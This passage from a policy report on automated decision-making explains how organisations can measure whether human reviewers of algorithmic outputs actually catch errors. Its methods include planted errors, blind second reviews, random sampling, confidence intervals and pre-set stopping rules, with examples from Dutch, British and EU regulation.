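Liability can also distort reviewers' decisions. Suppose a reviewer believes there is a 60% chance that the software is wrong. Her managers treat a mistaken override as a serious failure, worth 10 penalty points, and a mistaken acceptance as an understandable one, worth 3. Overriding carries an expected penalty of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, and accepting carries 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. She will protect herself by accepting an output that she thinks is probably wrong. In general, a reviewer who wants to avoid blame overrides only if:

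chance that the software is wrong > penalty for a wrong override ÷ (penalty for a wrong override + penalty for a wrong acceptance)

She needs to be 77% sure the software is wrong before she overrides it. If the managers swapped the penalties, she would override it when only 23% sure and reverse many correct outputs. Equal penalties set the threshold at 50%, which makes sense if both mistakes do equal harm. If wrongly stopping a benefit does more harm than wrongly paying it, the penalties should reflect that difference, not whether the reviewer agreed with the software.

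Organisations can reduce the distortion further by judging reviewers on how carefully they worked instead of on the outcome. A radiologist who searched the whole image, recorded her reasons and still missed a faint tumour should not face discipline just because the AI marked it. A detective who left contrary evidence out of a warrant request should face discipline even if the suspect turns out to be guilty. If a reviewer made a mistake because she had three minutes for a twelve-minute task, the senior owner who set the caseload should answer for it.

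## Testing whether human review works

An organisation can judge reviewers on how carefully they work only if it can measure that care. The simplest measures use records it already keeps, such as override logs and appeals, but these are easy to misread. Better tests take more work because somebody has to establish the right answer to each case.

### Override rates and time per case

The Dutch data protection authority suggests that organisations start by tracking how often reviewers reject the software's output, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes the software made. Suppose two offices each review 10,000 cases a month and override 20, a rate of 0.2%. In one, the software made 25 mistakes and reviewers corrected 20 of them. In the other, it made 500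 and reviewers corrected only the 20 obvious ones.

A blind second review would tell these offices apart. If a second reviewer examined 300 of the accepted cases without seeing the software's output or the first decision, they would probably find about 14 errors in the second office and none in the first. But finding no errors wouldn't prove that reviewers in the first office read the files, because accurate software leaves few errors to catch. To check that, the office has to plant errors and see whether reviewers notice them. Such tests could also help explain why Spanish police kept VioGén's rating in 95% of cases.

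A high override rate can be just as misleading. The people who judged used-car prices rejected 30% of the software's advice and did worse than the software alone. If managers set a target for overrides, reviewers can meet it by changing decisions that hardly matter.

Very short review times can prove that no review took place, as with the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each refusal. Long times prove little, because a file may be open while the reviewer is on the telephone. Averages can also hide a difference between approvals and refusals. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager who weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers but rejects another candidate with one click because of a low score. An auditor should therefore compare review times for approvals and refusals,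 and check which documents the reviewer opened.

### Planted errors

Security staff who screen X-ray images already work with planted errors. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether they found or missed each one.

A benefits agency could take closed cases with known answers, attach a wrong output to each and put them in the review queue, while blocking any decision on them from taking effect. The planted errors should resemble real faults. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide, gives two good examples: a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulent, and an address field left empty because the person's address is protected.

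The agency must also include cases with correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The test then measures both quantities in the earlier formula for when review helps.

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors. The best estimate is that they catch 60%, but chance has a large effect on so small a test. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

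95% interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of planted errors, p is the share caught and z is 1.96. With n = 20 and p = 0.6, this comes to (0.696 ± 0.235) ÷ 1.192, or about 39% to 78%.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

In the earlier example, where the software erred in 5% of cases and reviewers reversed 3% of correct outputs, reviewers had to catch 57% of errors to break even. All three intervals include 57%, so even a test with 400 planted errors would not show whether this review does more good than harm. A small test can still reveal that a review is very bad. If reviewers caught only 2 of 20 planted errors, the interval would be 3% to 30%, far below the 57% they need.

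The interval accounts only for chance. The result will overstate how well reviewers catch errors if the planted errors are cruder than real ones. It will also be too high if planted errors are much more common than real ones, because people become less vigilant when errors are rare.

### Blind second review of a random sample

A blind second review measures the errors that remain after the ordinary review. The sample should include cases that the software decided alone, since nobody has checked those.

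Suppose a second reviewer checks 300 random cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore can't comfortably rule out a 1% error rate, which would mean 1,000 wrong decisions a year for an agency that makes 100,000. After n cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, so the agency would need 3,000 such cases to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

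The 1% limit also holds only if the second reviewer notices every error. If they notice only 60%, the limit rises to about 1.7%. Both reviewers may miss the same error if the decisive document was never in the file, so the second reviewer should contact the claimant, employer or landlord for part of the sample.

In care assessments, a disagreement may not mean that either person was wrong. The agency can have two people assess the same cases blind and measure how often they disagree. If they disagree in 10% of cases, a 12% rate of disagreement with the original decisions is little cause for alarm.

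A similar test can show whether a flag influences the reviewer. The Dutch study *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) reports that many public bodies believe staff handle a case the same way whether or not software selected it. It did not test this belief. A public body could do so by giving the same files to two randomly chosen groups of staff and telling only one group that the software had flagged the files. If that group refused more claims, the flag would be affecting decisions.

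Random checks can test human review but cannot replace it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, says that occasional spot-checks are not enough for meaningful human involvement, because no human has been involved in the unchecked decisions.

### Comparisons with people and software alone

The comparison recommended earlier, between staff alone, the software alone and the two together, is fairest when all three decide the same cases. The correct answers should come from someone who has not seen any of those decisions. If the "correct" answers are old decisions by staff who had seen the software's score, the comparison will favour the software.

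The staff-only group's results may also understate what a properly maintained manual process could achieve, because people who have used the software for years may be out of practice without it.

The organisation should also compare results by group, counting wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately. Groups may be flagged at different rates because their base rates really differ, but comparing how often eligible people are refused shows which groups bear the mistakes. Small groups need larger samples. If 30 of the 300 people in a random sample belong to a minority and the second reviewer finds no errors among them, the minority's true error rate could still be almost 10%.

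### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

Two agencies can lose the same share of appeals even if one makes ten times as many wrong decisions. Suppose each refuses 10,000 claims, receives 200 appeals and loses 100 of them. One wrongly refuses 200 claims and the other 2,000, but most of the people wrongly refused by the second agency cannot understand the notice or give up. If the appeal decisions are right, the 100 successful appeals prove only that at least 1% of each agency's refusals were wrong. Likewise, the high share of contested aged-care decisions that were changed in Australia does not show how many of all such decisions were wrong.

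Appeals also leave out mistakes that favour the person or that the person cannot see. Someone who is paid too much has little reason to appeal, and a woman whose scan was wrongly cleared doesn't know that she has anything to challenge. A fall in appeals may mean that decisions have improved, or that the notices telling people about them have got worse. Appeals are more useful for finding the causes of errors than for counting them, because several successful appeals with the same cause can lead an agency to a fault in its data.

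### Missing outcomes and random checks

An agency usually learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. A lender sees repayments only from people it lent to, and a court sees missed hearings only among defendants it released. If software overlooks a kind of fraud, staff never investigate it, and their records make the software look better than it is.

Intervention can distort the outcomes too, as in Allegheny County, where a family that got help in time could count as a false alarm.

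The remedy is to check a random sample of the cases the software did not select. In the first example of benefit claims, the software left 94,250 claims unflagged, and 200 of them were wrong. A random check of 1,000 would find about two. From that result, the 95% interval for the number of wrong claims among all those unflagged would be about 50 to 680. The software caught 800 wrong claims, so its catch rate could be between 54% and 94%. The agency would need a larger sample for a precise figure, but without any random sample it could not estimate the rate at all. It should keep paying people while it checks their claims, because it has no reason to suspect them.

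To find out which applicants it wrongly refuses, a lender can approve a small random share of those it would normally turn down. With the profit and loss figures used for the nurse's loan, a loan with a 20% risk of default loses €200 on average, so 500 such loans would cost about €100,000. A lender may consider that worth paying, but it should not give people loans they clearly can't afford.

Researchers can study the effects of release decisions by comparing lenient and strict judges who receive similar cases, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York. They use this comparison because a court cannot release dangerous defendants at random.

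### Before launch and after every change

An organisation should begin with old cases whose outcomes it knows. The staff who will do the job should review them at the planned caseload, because a test that allows 30 minutes a file is poor evidence of how well they will review files in four minutes.

The next stage is to test the system on new cases without affecting the people concerned. The software scores each case, but staff decide as usual, without seeing the score. This tests the software on current data. To test the reviewers, a separate team can review copies of the same cases with the score visible and record decisions that never take effect. If both tests go well, the organisation can introduce the system in a few randomly chosen offices and compare them with the rest. Amsterdam's trial on new applications revealed faults that its tests on old ones had not.

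A test result applies only to the arrangement the organisation tested, as HMRC's Child Benefit rollout showed. The organisation should test again after a new software version, a new data source, the arrival of inexperienced staff or a rise in caseload. *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements* treats when to update the tests as unsettled. A reasonable compromise is a small test every month and a full one after any of these changes, with fresh cases each time so that reviewers can't learn the answers.

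### Stopping rules

Once a system is running, managers will be reluctant to call a poor result a failure. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that, without concrete standards, an organisation can later defend almost any form of oversight as the best possible. Organisations should therefore decide before deployment which results would make them stop using the system.

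An audit toolkit, ICO's *Human review*, asks organisations to write down the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. It also suggests agreeing on a fallback, such as manual review, and how long it will stand in while developers fix the problem. For an agency that considers an error rate of 1% acceptable, the rules might be:

| Monthly blind review of 300 refusals | What the agency does |
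|---|---|
| 0 to 6 errors | Corrects them and continues |
| 7 to 15 errors | Draws a second sample within a week and looks for a common cause |
| 16 or more errors | Stops using the software for refusals, returns to manual decisions and reopens recent cases |

If the true error rate is 1%, about 3% of samples will contain seven or more errors by chance. Over 12 months, the agency then has a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, which is why seven errors lead to a second sample instead of a shutdown. Sixteen errors would be almost impossible at a 1% error rate.

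The agency also needs a rule for responding to a single serious incident. For example, a police force should suspend facial recognition searches after one arrest based only on a face match, until it knows how the arrest happened.

### Attempts to require these tests

Green wanted agencies to prove by experiment, before using an algorithm, that people can oversee it. Walter's (2023) ZEW policy brief, *Human Oversight Done Right*, proposed testing oversight for every high-risk use under the AI Act and giving reviewers feedback on their past decisions. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* went further, calling for compulsory randomised trials as part of the assessment that a high-risk system must pass before sale. It argued that nobody should deploy a system in its tested form if people could not prevent its biases. The article cited an experiment in which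 people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and with an explanation of the algorithm.

EU lawmakers did not adopt these proposals. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, but it does not require the tests to include human reviewers. A compulsory trial before sale would also have been incomplete, because a provider can test its screen design with volunteers but cannot test the effects of each future customer's caseload and management. Deployers would have to test those themselves.

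Technical standards may eventually fill in some of the detail. In April 2025, the position paper listed two projects under way: a Trustworthiness Framework by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard that was then a committee draft. The paper suggests starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the result is unclear. But a clear pass on a checklist doesn't show that reviewers catch errors, so it would be safer to require the experiment wherever a wrong decision does serious harm.

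Recent findings suggest that few organisations know how well their reviews work. Drouen and colleagues sent questionnaires to 86 Dutch public service bodies, received 36 complete replies and held discussions with 11 bodies. All 11 ran periodic checks, but for some this meant checking that the tool worked technically. Drouen and colleagues could not establish whether the tools rested on validated statistics, and some bodies were still working out which tools they had. The bodies had generally not considered the risk of discrimination explicitly when developing and managing their tools. Yet the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, a letter about the tax authority, requires checks for discrimination, both in advance and periodically, if such tools are used without a specific law.

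The British results are similar. The regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most police forces could not show that they had done the required audits of their face searches.

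### Cost, deception and being watched

Experiments need specialists in research methods, whom small organisations may not be able to afford. Simpler tests can take less staff time than expected. In the office that receives 400 flags a day, a blind review of 300 files at 12 minutes each would take 60 hours, less than one day's work for its 14 reviewers. Small lenders or councils that use the same software could share test cases and combine their results, but each would still need to check its own staff and workload.

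Planted errors raise an ethical objection because they deceive staff, take time from real cases, and could hurt someone if a false record got into a real file. An organisation can tell staff that it plants errors without saying when, use fictional people or closed cases, and remove each error as soon as the reviewer has decided. A hospital should use a separate set of training scans, since a false tumour on a waiting patient's scan could lead to a needless biopsy. Managers should use the results to improve training and working conditions, and should not discipline anyone for a single miss. Two or three planted errors per reviewer are far too few to rank people.

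Reviewers who know they are being watched may also work more carefully than usual, so a test announced for a particular week will measure their best effort. Planting a few errors throughout the year reduces this problem because reviewers can't sustain the extra care indefinitely. A blind review of decisions made several months earlier largely avoids it, provided nobody knew at the time which cases would be checked.
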